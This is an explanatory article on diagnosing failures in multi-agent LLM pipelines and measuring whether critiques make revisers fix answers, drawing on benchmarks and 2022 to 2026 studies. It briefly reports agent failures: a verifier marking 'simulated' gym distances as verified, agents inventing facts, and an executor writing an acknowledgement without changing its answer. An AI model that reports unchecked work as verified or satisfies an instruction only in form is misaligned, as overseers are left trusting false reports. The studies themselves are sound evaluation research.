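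Outputs show the order of events but not the input each component received. Suppose a critic writes, "The date matches the source," when it doesn't. If the critic's prompt contained the web page, the critic misread it. If the program had truncated the page to save space, the critic had no date to compare against and made up the check, so the developer should look at the program first. The output is the same in both cases. The Yoda critique in LangChain's example is hard to explain for the same reason.

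Chen and colleagues also examined the 184 failed runs in Who&When, an earlier benchmark whose logs contain the agents' outputs but not their full inputs. They judged that a developer could not reliably attribute at least 21% of those failures from the logs.

### What are the best results on Who&When?

Researchers still use Who&When more than any newer benchmark to compare attribution methods. It contains 126 runs by automatically assembled teams of agents, averaging 8.7 steps, and 58 runs by Magentic-One, averaging 51.6 steps. Human annotators labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run.

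One of the highest published scores comes from *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), whose method named the exact faulty step in 50.0% of runs. A detector trained on successful runs picks out the most unusual 20% of steps in a failed run, and an existing attribution method then examines those steps and their immediate neighbours. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reached 46.7% with the correct answers supplied, and *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) did about as well without them.

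| Exact step named | Automatic teams | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess, from Zhu and colleagues | 15.1% | 4.6% |
| Original results from 2025 | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| Luo and colleagues | 54.8% | 29.3% |
| Bakish and colleagues | 55.2% | 29.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 58.7% | 31.0% |

Accuracy has clearly improved since 2025, but the differences between the recent methods mean little. Overall scores of 50.0% and 46.7% are only six runs apart (92 and 86 out of 184), and the studies used different models.

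The way a program presents the trace seems to matter more than these small differences suggest. When Luo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the whole log and the correct answer in a single prompt, it found the faulty step in 28.3% of all runs. In the Magentic-One runs, it found the step in only 2 of 58, about as often as random guessing would. When they arranged the trace using their own method, the same model found the faulty step in 46.2% of all runs and in 19 of the 58 Magentic-One runs.

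Their method works backwards from the final answer. For a team whose agents delegate work, it keeps every step by the agent that gave that answer. It then finds the steps where another agent produced material that this agent received, and the steps that supplied instructions or inputs to either agent. It links steps using recorded hand-overs and distinctive numbers, names or phrases that appear in more than one step. The model reads the selected steps in detail, alongside a brief overview of the whole run. A person can read a long trace in a similar way, by searching for earlier appearances of the wrong value in the final answer.

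Faulty steps are still hard to find in longer runs. Luo and colleagues also tested LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 runs averaging 156 steps, without giving the model the correct answers. Their best score for finding the exact step was 23.6%. The model came within five steps of the labelled step in 36.2% of runs, but it missed by about 35 steps on average.

Counting near misses as correct can make results on short runs look better than they are. In a test in *DeFA* (2026), a model examined the Who&When runs one step at a time. It named the exact faulty step in 27.2% of runs, came within one step in 41.3% and within three in 60.9%. But a margin of three steps either side of a guess covers up to seven steps, which is most of a typical nine-step run.

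The same caution applies to a ranked list of suspect steps. Zhu and colleagues' method placed the labelled step in its top three in 60.3% of runs by the automatic teams, but three random guesses would include that step in up to about 45% of runs. On the Magentic-One runs, the method succeeded in 30.5% and guessing would succeed in about 14%, so the list saves a developer more work relative to guessing on those runs.

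A method can also score well because of where the labels happen to fall. On Naagarajan and Streif's own data, a rule that always named the last step, without reading any of the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time. The convention for abandoned tasks had put most labels near the end. On the failures with a decisive step that replay could confirm, the rule fell to near chance. They therefore recommend reporting a difference:

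gain = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best rule based only on position

The methods they tested showed no gain on abandoned tasks, though several published systems kept a clear advantage on other data. Favouring certain positions in the trace can improve accuracy. Zhu and colleagues' method deliberately favours early steps, and removing this preference lowered its accuracy from 29.6% to 27.0% on the automatic teams. However, the preference reflects where errors usually occur and gives a developer no evidence about the particular run.

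Planting an error avoids some of the uncertainty in human labels. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a much larger benchmark of 12,326 failed runs. Its builders inserted one error into each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed, so they know which step caused the failure. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes the single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". Models can evidently find some faults very reliably, at least when there is one agent and one planted error. Natural failures may be harder because they often contain more than one mistake.

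### Did the trace already contain evidence of the error?

A reader can learn from a failed run without deciding which step was decisive. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for where an error entered the run and for anything in the trace that contradicted it. They had Claude read 95 failed runs in full, including 88 from Who&When, and complete a 38-field form for each. Every field that names a step must cite a specific place in the trace, so others can check it. They did not measure how closely human annotators would agree with the forms.

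Across the 88 Who&When runs, Claude placed the origin of the error at the step human annotators had labelled decisive in 40 runs, at an earlier step in 37 and at a later step in 11. When Claude chose an earlier step, a plan or a list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption that the labelled step acted on. In most of the 11 runs where it chose a later step, the agents had repaired the labelled error, and a different one caused the failure.

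The researchers also found a problem with the benchmark. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter blocked a call by the orchestrator and the run crashed. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark's labels attribute the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25. An agent may well have made a mistake earlier in these runs, but a label that identifies only an agent omits the crash. Accuracy on the Magentic-One runs therefore partly measures how well a method reproduces questionable labels.

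In 68 of the 95 failed runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure appeared. The 68 runs divide as follows:

- In 41, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it.
- In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on unchanged.
- In 7, an agent acted on the evidence, but the run still failed.
- The remaining run presumably falls under the form's category for evidence that no agent saw.

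Wang and colleagues report that no agent acted on the evidence in 88% of cases. This matches 60 of the 68 runs that contained such evidence, the 60 being the sum of the 41 and 19 runs. Those 60 runs are 63% of all the failed runs.

The study shows that a developer reading a failed run will often find something in the trace that already conflicted with the answer. The percentages don't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the sample excludes successful runs, including any runs in which an agent noticed a contradiction and corrected its answer.

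Sometimes the agent responsible for checking had the evidence. In one run, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Faulty checks of this general kind appeared in 44 runs, but the original errors behind them varied:

| Origin of the error that the check failed to catch | Runs |
|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 16 |
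| Invented fact or result | 16 |
| Corrupted hand-over between agents | 6 |
| Misread or ignored observation | 4 |
| Defective instructions | 2 |

A developer who finds that a critic approved a wrong answer still needs to know what the critic should have checked. Catching an invented fact requires checking its source, and catching a corrupted hand-over requires comparing it with the user's original question. In the bridge example, the critic should have compared the date with the right sentence on the page.

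Noticing a problem didn't reliably lead to a fix either. An agent, tool or verifier flagged something wrong in 29 of the 95 runs. The agents responded in some way in 34 runs, usually by retrying or writing a new plan, but the response never fully removed the mistaken information. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the information that had caused the problem. Anyone reading a trace should therefore check whether the wrong value survived a retry, even if the agent says it is taking a new approach.

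### Do a model's critiques help people find flaws?

The experts who labelled TraceElephant could discuss difficult cases with one another, but someone reviewing a pipeline alone may have only the critic's text for help. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) gives some early evidence on whether such text is useful. The researchers trained a model to criticise summaries that focused on one aspect of a longer passage. In one example, a summary describes a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique is that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

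The researchers asked people to write as many criticisms of each summary as they could. Some worked without help, while others saw up to eight critiques by the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. Each critique came with the model's own score for how helpful it was likely to be.

Some of the summaries contained a deliberate flaw, which their writers recorded. Readers without help found 27% of these flaws, and those who saw the model's critiques found 45%, with a margin of about 5 points on each figure.

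Assisted readers might have made more criticisms partly because they accepted bad suggestions, so the writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether each criticism was valid. They found 71% of the criticisms from assisted readers valid, compared with 73% of those from unassisted readers. Assisted readers made 0.96 valid criticisms per summary, and unassisted readers made 0.62. These figures imply that assisted readers also made more invalid criticisms, roughly 0.39 per summary compared with 0.23.

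The readers edited only 15.3% of the model's critiques that they accepted. With help, they criticised 78% of the summaries written by the model, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Because these summaries had no planted flaw with a known location, the ratings alone do not show whether the assisted readers judged them more accurately.

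This experiment is encouraging evidence that critiques can help people search for faults, but it differs from reading a pipeline trace in ways that could change the result. The readers saw several possible criticisms and knew their job was to find faults. The model had to produce criticism even when a summary was perfect. A trace may contain a single critique that approves the draft, as ChatGPT's usually did on the Self-Refine mathematics problems. A reader who trusts that approval might search less carefully than someone who had seen no critique. A revision that follows an accurate critique might also look trustworthy even if the reviser has introduced a new mistake elsewhere.

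Saunders and colleagues did not test these possibilities. An experiment on traces would need to give different groups of readers the same final answers, some right and some wrong, and show the earlier stages to only some of the groups. It would also need to count separately how often readers accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones, because a trace that makes readers more suspicious of every answer would lower the first count and raise the second.

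## How often does a critique change the answer, and does the change help?

A developer can find a fault by reading one trace closely, but one trace can't show whether the critique stage is worth having, because a critic that helps correct one answer may make the next one wrong. To find out, the developer has to run the pipeline on many questions with known answers and count how many revisions corrected a wrong draft, how many made a correct draft wrong, and how many did neither.

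Three events need separate counts:

- Detection: the critic rejects a draft that is wrong.
- Uptake: the answer changes after the rejection.
- Repair: the new answer is right.

The critic may approve a wrong draft. Even if it rejects the draft, the reviser may return it unchanged or replace it with another wrong answer. The critic can also reject a correct draft, but this does harm only if the reviser then changes the answer.

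Final accuracy depends on just two of these outcomes:

final accuracy = draft accuracy + repair rate − damage rate

Every term is a share of all questions. If 60 of 100 drafts are right, and the later stages repair 10 answers and damage 4, the pipeline ends with 66 right answers. Miscorrections don't affect the total because they replace one wrong answer with another. The identity is true by definition, but it is useful because accuracy can stay the same even when the later stages repair ten answers and damage ten others.

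If the reviser runs only after a rejection, each rate breaks down further:

repair rate = share of drafts that are wrong × detection rate × uptake × share of changes that are right

damage rate = share of drafts that are right × false rejection rate × uptake

Uptake is the share of rejected drafts that the reviser changes, measured over wrong drafts in the first line and right drafts in the second. The second line needs no final term because, if a question has only one right answer, any change to that answer makes it wrong.

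### Three critics judge the same 100 drafts

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) gives counts for the whole chain. The test used 100 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad mathematics problems, all with plain numbers as answers so that a program could mark them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted each problem once and got 52 right.

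Three critics then judged the same saved drafts: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself, as self-review; gpt-oss-20b, a mid-sized model from a different family; and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that could solve almost none of the problems. No critic had access to the correct answers. When a critic rejected a draft, Gemini received the draft and the critique and had one attempt at a revision.

| | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
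|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts rejected, of 48 | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| of these, repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| of these, changed to another wrong answer | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| of these, unchanged | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Right drafts rejected, of 52 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| of these, damaged | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| of these, unchanged | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Right answers at the end | 52 + 9 − 3 = 58 | 52 + 12 − 0 = 64 | 52 + 0 − 0 = 52 |

Self-review detected 85% of the wrong drafts and gpt-oss-20b only 56%, yet gpt-oss-20b's critiques led to more repairs. The difference arose during revision. After self-review, the reviser changed 32 of the 41 rejected wrong drafts, and 9 of the new answers were right. After gpt-oss-20b's critiques, it changed 24 of 27, and 12 were right. A developer who chose between the two critics by detection rate would therefore have ended up with fewer repairs.

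A critic can reach a high detection rate by rejecting many drafts. Self-review rejected 59 of the 100 drafts, including more than a third of the correct ones. A rejection also doesn't prove that the critic found the real mistake. If a draft contains an arithmetic error and the critic objects to a correct step instead, the rejection still counts as a detection.

The weakest critic failed in the opposite way, by approving almost everything. In one case it restated the draft's reasoning in confident language and endorsed the final answer of 6, when the right answer was 133. The critic roughly doubled the tokens used per problem without changing any answers.

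Tanveer stresses that the study is small, with one drafter, one benchmark, one prompt for the critics and one round of revision. The 12-point gain with gpt-oss-20b is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0005), but self-review's 6-point gain could be (p = 0.146), and so could the difference between the two critics' final scores (p = 0.238). The evidence on false rejections is much stronger. Self-review rejected 17 correct drafts that gpt-oss-20b accepted, and the reverse never happened. Some of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were cut off and counted as acceptances, so its true detection rate may be higher than 56%.

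Tanveer's title attributes the difference to the critic's capability, but the study's design can't establish that. The critics also came from different model families, and gpt-oss-20b's condition used nearly twice as many extra tokens per problem as self-review (2,844 against 1,539). Any of these factors could have contributed to the difference. Separating them would require several critics from each family.

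### The reviser ignored most of the false rejections

Self-review rejected 18 right drafts but damaged only 3 answers, because the reviser returned the same answer for the other 15. If the reviser had changed all 18, with everything else the same, the pipeline would have finished with 52 + 9 − 18 = 43 right answers, compared with 52 with no critic.

One of the damaged answers came from a problem about counting circles. The draft correctly answered 17. The critique cited the nine-point circle theorem, a real result about triangles, to argue that some of the circles must coincide. The reviser then changed the answer to 7.

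The evidence against the critic is the 18 false rejections, not the three answers that changed from right to wrong. Tanveer emphasizes those three, but each problem has only one right number, so any change to a right answer makes it wrong.

The reviser ignored 83% of the false rejections (15 of 18) but only 22% of the correct ones (9 of 41). This seems more selective than Tanveer's term "revision inertia" implies, since a general tendency to keep answers would presumably have led the reviser to ignore both at similar rates. The reviser may have solved each problem again. It would then tend to reach the same answer on problems it could solve reliably and a different answer on problems where it had been guessing, whatever the critique contained. Tanveer ran no revisions without a critique, so the counts cannot confirm this.

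Either way, the low damage rate depends on both this critic and this reviser. If a developer switched to a reviser that follows critiques more readily, the damage could rise sharply even with the same critic. False rejections are therefore worth reporting separately, even when they have done no harm so far.

### A more precise critic can have less effect

Tanveer concludes that developers should care more about a critic's precision than its detection rate. Precision, the share of rejections that are correct, was 27 of 28 for gpt-oss-20b and 41 of 59 for self-review. A much larger study, *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), found that precision alone isn't enough. It ran 4,181 Omni-MATH problems through two arrangements of the same model, gpt-oss-120b.

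In the pipeline, a planner breaks the problem down, an executor answers it, and a reviewer either submits the answer or sends it back with advice. The executor can keep its answer despite the advice. In the group discussion, which Yang and colleagues call broadcast, three copies of the model work on one shared answer and must all approve it before submission. If a submitted answer is wrong, both arrangements can try again after feedback from an evaluator.

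| | Pipeline | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful warnings followed by a changed answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Repairs guided by the reviewer | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Right answers kept despite a false warning | 92% | 71% |
| Right at the first submission | 72.8% | 78.6% |
| Right in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline's reviewer was right more often, but two thirds of its useful warnings had no effect. In one trace, the reviewer wrote a corrected final answer, but the pipeline submitted the old one. Among problems where the first answer was wrong, the pipeline did not use the critique in 48.8% of cases, compared with 26.2% for the discussion. Failed attempts to fix the answer were somewhat more common in the discussion (48.1% against 40.2%), so the pipeline's main weakness was that it often did not act on the critique.

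Uptake probably explains only part of the difference between the pipeline and the discussion. If the repair rate covers the same warnings as the uptake rate, about 15% of the changed answers became correct in the pipeline, compared with about 31% in the discussion. The discussion also generated about 50% more tokens, which may have helped.

The two uptake figures also aren't directly comparable. In the discussion, a copy of the model that objects can replace the shared answer itself, and nothing goes forward until all three agree, which partly explains the high uptake. The pipeline lets the executor disregard advice. This loses some repairs but also protects right answers from false warnings. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as evidence about two complete designs rather than a single cause.

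They then tried to raise uptake within the pipeline by requiring the executor to acknowledge each critique in words. Uptake instead fell from 33.6% to 17.5%, and final accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The executor could satisfy the new instruction by writing an acknowledgement without changing its answer. Anyone reading a trace should therefore compare the answers before and after a critique, and give little weight to the reviser's stated agreement.

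Another variant placed the critique directly in the executor's working context, where it was harder to bypass. Accuracy (86.3%) and uptake (22.7%) were both higher than with forced acknowledgement. Yang and colleagues say this supports their view that critiques have more effect when the executor receives them more directly.

The comparison with the original pipeline does not fit that view well. The new variant was about a point more accurate, but its uptake was 11 points lower, so greater uptake cannot explain the gain. The researchers acknowledge that not all the direct measures of uptake improved, and they call their evidence "directional rather than causal". They also can't tell whether the executor failed to take in the critiques or gave them less weight than its own reasoning.

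A smaller repeat of the experiment used Google's Gemma 3 27B for the acting roles. The pipeline's reviewer was again more precise (88.1% against 72.2%), and its useful critiques again changed far fewer answers (9.2% against 74.2%), so the gap between precision and uptake doesn't seem to be limited to one model. But the ranking of the designs by overall performance changed, so a developer can't use uptake alone to predict which design will solve the most problems.

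### Most changes can be wrong while accuracy rises

Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, examined whether changed answers were right. They tested five models on mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Either a model reviewed its own answer once, or three copies of a model debated over five rounds, each seeing the others' answers. Across 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method, between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong.

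The percentage of changes that end in a wrong answer does not by itself show that revision lowers accuracy. It includes answers that were already wrong, and under the accuracy identity only changes from right to wrong reduce accuracy. In Tanveer's study, half of the changes that followed gpt-oss-20b's critiques ended in a wrong answer, but accuracy still rose by 12 points because all of those answers had already been wrong.

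The same thing happened in one of the debates run by Nilayam and colleagues. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, 84% of gpt-4.1's changed answers were wrong, yet accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. Part of that gain may have come from voting, since a debate can settle on the answer that most copies of the model prefer. The result still casts doubt on their claim that extra rounds cannot improve expected accuracy when most changes are wrong. Extra rounds help if they correct more wrong answers than they spoil right ones, no matter how many wrong answers they replace with other wrong answers.

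The study's figures for damage are hard to reconcile with its accuracy results. Nilayam and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of changes started from a right answer. When gpt-4.1 reviewed its own answers to the science questions, it changed 21.7% of them, and about a third of the changes were right. At those rates, revision would have repaired about 7% of all answers and damaged less than 0.5%, so accuracy should have risen by about 7 points. Instead, it fell by 2. Answers that the marking program could not read may explain part of the discrepancy. Until the discrepancy is resolved, the study is better evidence of how often changes produce wrong answers than of how often revision does harm.

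#### A changed answer is an imperfect sign of detection

Because the pipelines in this study had no separate critic with a verdict to record, the researchers treated any change in the answer as a sign that the model had detected a problem. They acknowledge that this measure is weak, since a model can change its answer without detecting a problem, or detect one and leave the answer unchanged.

An answer can change even when the model has not detected an error. The model may solve the question again and make a mistake, or write the same value in another form. In one case, the marking program counted a change from 12π to 37.7 as a new answer, though the two are equal after rounding. This case came from a check of 30 transitions, most of them chosen because they were likely to be difficult. The human annotator and the program agreed on 22 of the 30. Most of the disagreements came from confusion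 about how to label unreadable answers, and agreement rose to 28 after the researchers allowed for this and for one labelling mistake.

The measure also doesn't count errors that the critic detects but the reviser ignores. Applied to Tanveer's self-review, it would count 32 of the 48 errors as detected instead of 41, and it would leave out the 15 false rejections that the reviser ignored. The critic would therefore appear to miss more errors and raise fewer false alarms than it does.

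The change rate also depends heavily on which model does the revising. In debates on difficult MATH-500 problems, gpt-4.1 changed 9.2% of its answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 1.3%, although both began with similar accuracy (76% and 79%). A model with a higher change rate doesn't necessarily detect more errors, and gpt-4.1 may simply have a greater tendency to revise its answers.

A pipeline with a separate critique stage avoids much of this trouble if the trace records the critic's verdict in its own field. The developer can then count rejections and changes separately.

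### Does the information in the critique explain the difference?

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether models can correct themselves. Self-Refine reported in 2023 that its loop improved answers on many tasks. Tanveer recounts two later findings that challenge or qualify this claim. Jie Huang and colleagues found that models asked to correct their own reasoning without outside help did not improve and often got worse. Gladys Tyen and colleagues found that models were poor at locating logical mistakes but corrected them reliably once told where the mistakes were.

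Tanveer argues that self-review reverses the second finding, since it detected most errors but repaired few. This claim is probably too strong, because rejecting a draft is much easier than locating its mistake. A critic that rejects 59 drafts out of 100 will catch many errors even if it cannot locate them. The older finding suggests the hypothesis that a critique helps to the extent that it gives the reviser information it did not already have.

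#### When the critique contains the right value

The highest repair rates come from chemistry. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, replaced the critic with an ordinary program that picks out checkable claims in an answer, such as a molecular formula, and compares them with reference databases. If a claim doesn't match, the program gives the model the reference value and prompts it to answer again.

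The researchers tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on 528 prompts. When the program flagged a real error, the model repaired it 80% to 97% of the time, depending on the kind of claim. The error rate among the formulas the models committed to fell from 22% to 4%.

Polat and colleagues derive an equation that is the accuracy identity written in terms of errors. Here, repair success covers both uptake and whether the new answer is right:

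error afterwards = error before × (1 − detection rate × repair success) + damage

For formulas, the program detected 82% of errors and the model repaired 97% of those. With damage left out, the equation gives 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97), or about 4.5%, close to the 4% observed. For formation energies, which measure the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, the program detected only 19% of errors, and the error rate fell only from 31% to 24%. This system's main limitation was detecting errors, whereas self-review in Tanveer's study detected many errors but repaired few.

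A repair rate of 97% mostly measures whether a model will copy a value it is given. The researchers grade the answer against the same databases that supply the value, so a model that copies it will normally be right. Supplying values this way is useful in a product, but copying them is far easier than finding the flaw in an olympiad solution after a critic has objected to it.

High uptake is also dangerous when the reference data is unsuitable. In a related test on physical constants, the program wrongly flagged five correct answers from the two leading commercial models, and the models replaced them with wrong ones. This happened because the reference data used an outdated convention, and it stopped once the researchers corrected the data. For a property called the band gap, a simple check flagged 116 values as errors, but 107 of them were correct experimental values, because the database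 held calculated values, which run lower than measured ones.

Correcting a fact does not always improve the final answer either. On 52 tasks where the model had to use a fact in a further step, such as calculating a molar mass from a formula, accuracy was about the same with the program's corrections (80%) as without them (83%). An audit found that 203 of 205 flags concerned claims irrelevant to the answer. Accuracy reached 90% only after the researchers extended the program to check the calculated result as well.

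#### When the critique contains a test result

Terminal agents, which complete computing tasks by typing commands, fall between these cases because they can check their work by running it. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten of them on 89 tasks, with three runs of each. They used language models to find the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution, then rebuilt the computer's state at that point and marked the solution with the official test. This let them compare the agent's own check with the test result.

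In one run, the agent had to complete a mathematical proof in a format that a program can check. Its first version failed, and the error message showed the line and the two expressions that did not match. The agent rewrote that part, and the new version passed. The message didn't contain the answer, but it was far more specific than a critic's opinion that the proof looked wrong.

The agents checked their work 99.5% of the time. Their checks caught 61% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49% of the errors they caught. When a check flagged an error, the error was real 93% of the time. Passing the check was much weaker evidence that a solution was right, since only 52% of the first solutions that passed were right, compared with about 32% of all first solutions.

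Accuracy nevertheless rose from 32% for first solutions to 57% at the end of the runs. Luo and colleagues classify only the agent's first round of checking, but later work evidently improved accuracy too. For GPT-5.5, the published rates imply that about 19 points of a 29-point gain came from errors the agent caught in the first round and then repaired. The remaining 10 points or so must come mainly from errors the agent missed in the first round and fixed later.

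#### Comparing the studies

Repair rates rise with the amount of information the reviser received:

| Source of the critique | What the reviser received | Detected errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review, Tanveer | The same model's criticism | 22% |
| gpt-oss-20b, Tanveer | Another model's criticism | 44% |
| Terminal agents, Luo and colleagues | Results of tests and commands | 49% on average |
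| Database check, Polat and colleagues | The reference value | 80% to 97% |

The pattern fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because the rows also differ in task and model, and Tanveer's reviser had one attempt while the terminal agents could keep working.

Comparisons within the chemistry study are more informative because the models and questions stay the same. When the models criticised their own answers without a database, they fixed 35 wrong formation energies and broke 55 right ones. An extra check flagged an answer if the model gave different values on repeated attempts. This raised the detection rate for formation energies from 19% to about 94%, but accuracy did not improve.

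The extra check flagged the model's answer as unreliable without supplying a better one. Only 46% of the flagged answers were right after the model tried again. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 80% to 97%, because many of the flagged answers were already right. For Claude Sonnet 5, the check flagged 94% of the right answers. False alarms, rather than the missing reference value, therefore explain some of the disappointing result. Even so, a model that has never learned a compound's formation energy is unlikely to produce it just because it is asked again.

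The information in the critique can't explain other results. The terminal agents all received the same general kind of feedback, yet their repair rates ranged from 24% for Qwen3.5-9B to 76% for GLM-5.2. Agents with higher repair rates also had much higher final accuracy. Some of the spread may reflect which errors each model made and caught, but skill at using the feedback is the more obvious explanation. In the pipeline Yang and colleagues studied, the executor sometimes kept a wrong answer even when the critique contained a corrected one.

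In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tested the reviser's role more directly by keeping the draft and critique fixed on a set of writing tasks and changing only the model that revised. Larger revisers followed the same critique more closely and improved the text more. When the researchers instead kept the draft and reviser fixed and used a larger critic, the critiques received higher ratings, but on average the reviser followed them no more closely and the text improved little more than it had with the smaller critic.

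These results may not carry over to mathematics, because writing has no single right answer and a language model rated both the critiques and how well the reviser followed them. They are still evidence that a better critique is not enough. The most plausible reading of all this evidence is that information matters most when the reviser lacks a fact it cannot work out for itself. When the reviser could in principle find the answer, its own ability and the pipeline's rules for accepting changes seem to matter at least as much.

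## Did the critique cause the revision?

The reviser also reads the question and the draft, so it may correct a mistake without using the critique. The texts would appear in the same order in the trace whether or not it used the critique.

A trace in *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) shows how easy it is to mistake this order for a cause. The model solves a geometry problem, then criticises and corrects its solution, over four rounds. In the problem, triangle ABC has AB equal to BC, the figure shows an angle of 124°, and the right answer is 28°. In the second round, the solution reaches 28° by a doubtful argument about exterior angles. The critic objects, and the corrector writes a new derivation that also ends in 28°. The researchers call this critique "the pivotal intervention" and credit it with producing a valid derivation.

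The texts don't support this account. The critique proposes the equation 124° + x + 90° = 180°, which would make x equal to −34°, but the corrector doesn't use it. The new derivation is also wrong, because it makes the angles at B and C equal, when AB = BC implies that the angles at A and C are equal. The model had dropped this derivation by the fourth round. The answer was 28° before the critique and in every round after it. The corrector also reworded the solution in the first round, when the critic had found no errors, so the corrector can rewrite a solution even when the critic has no objection.

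### What can reach the reviser?

The critique depends on the draft, and the revision depends on both, as well as on the reviser's instructions and chance. A mistake in the draft can therefore affect the revision through the critique, or directly if the reviser detects it in the draft. This makes the draft a common cause of the critique and the revision. Obvious mistakes are easy to detect at both stages, so accurate critiques and successful revisions will tend to occur together even if the reviser never uses the critiques. To measure the effect of critiques, a developer has to change the critique and keep everything else the same, rather than compare saved traces that have good critiques with those that have bad ones.

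If the program builds the reviser's prompt entirely from recorded texts, and the call has no access to earlier calls, then nothing else from the earlier stages reached the reviser. The critic may have worked out the right answer before it wrote the critique, but if the critique omits that answer, the reviser never received it. If the revision then contains the right answer, the reviser must have worked it out from the texts in its prompt. The developer can also recreate that prompt exactly and edit one part of it. Reasoning steps inside a single call are not separated this cleanly.

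The guarantee fails if a stage continues an unsaved conversation, or reads a file or memory that other stages can write to. In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic ran the whole loop in one context. The program added a critique request, the model's critique and a revision request in turn, so the critique request, which listed the kinds of harm to look for, was still in the context when the model wrote the revision. That request could have guided the change, but a developer who had saved only the draft, critique and revision would not have a record of it.

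The critic and reviser may also be the same model, so the reviser can find or miss the same mistakes as the critic without reading the critique.

### How can a developer test a critique?

The developer starts with one saved draft and the reviser's complete prompt, then reruns only the reviser. Each version of the test changes the text in the critique's place:

1. **Keep the same critique.** Many reruns with the original text show how much the revision varies by chance.
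2. **Remove the critique.** The reruns show how often the reviser changes the draft anyway.
3. **Replace the critique.** A generic request, such as "Improve the answer", tests whether the specific objection matters or any prompt to revise would do. A critique from another problem tests whether the reviser reacts to the mere presence of criticism.
4. **Insert a false critique.** An objection to a correct step shows whether the reviser will follow the text when it is wrong.

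The effect is a difference between two rates:

effect = change rate with the original critique − change rate with the replacement

Take the theatre problem again, in which two tickets at £12 each and a programme at a third of the ticket price come to £28. The draft charges the full £12 for the programme and answers £36. The critique points out that the programme costs £4, and the reviser answers £28. The developer then runs the reviser 100 times with each text. All the counts in this table are invented:

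| Text in the critique's place | Changed the answer | Answered £28 | Charged for only one ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original critique | 90 | 88 | 0 |
| Nothing | 60 | 55 | 1 |
| "Improve the answer" | 70 | 62 | 2 |
| Critique of another problem | 58 | 53 | 1 |
| False critique: "The question asks for one ticket" | 80 | 30 | 41 |

The original critique raises the change rate from 60 to 90, a gain of 30 points over no critique. It raises the rate by only 20 points over the generic request, so about a third of the 30-point effect comes from any request to improve. The original critique also raises the rate of right answers by 33 points over no critique and 26 over the generic request.

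Even with 100 reruns, the 30-point effect has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. A developer who reran the reviser only once without the critique would see an unchanged draft 40% of the time, and might wrongly conclude that the critique was essential.

The test also cannot show whether the critique was necessary for the change in the one run that a user complained about. The answer changes in 90 of 100 runs with the critique and in 60 of 100 without it. If all 60 would also have changed with the critique, then 30 of the 90 changes needed it. At the other extreme, the 10 runs that kept the draft despite the critique might all have changed without it. Only 50 runs would then change either way, and 40 of the 90 changes needed the critique. The probability that the critique was necessary for a particular change is therefore between 33% and 44%.

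In this example, the false critique has a strong effect, because 41 runs follow it and charge for one ticket. This shows that the reviser acts on the content of the critique, but also that a critic that makes mistakes could do a lot of damage. Developers should run the test on both correct and incorrect drafts and average the results over many questions.

The reviser's instructions can also affect the result. LangChain's template makes revision conditional on the critique, so removing the critique might stop the revision for that reason alone. The generic request would be a better comparison, since the reviser would still be told to make a change, but not what is wrong.

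### Do revisions improve without a critique?

In one of its 2022 experiments, Anthropic had the model revise its harmful responses without writing a critique first. The researchers scored the revisions for harmlessness with a preference model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. Revisions that followed a critique scored better for small models, but the researchers found no noticeable difference for large models, although the revisions with critiques always scored slightly higher.

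They also read samples from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. Some critiques were reasonable, but many were inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original responses.

The critiques may have added so little because the revision request already included an instruction to remove "any and all harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content". In one of Anthropic's examples, the response recommends an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi. A capable model given that instruction hardly needs a critique to find the problem.

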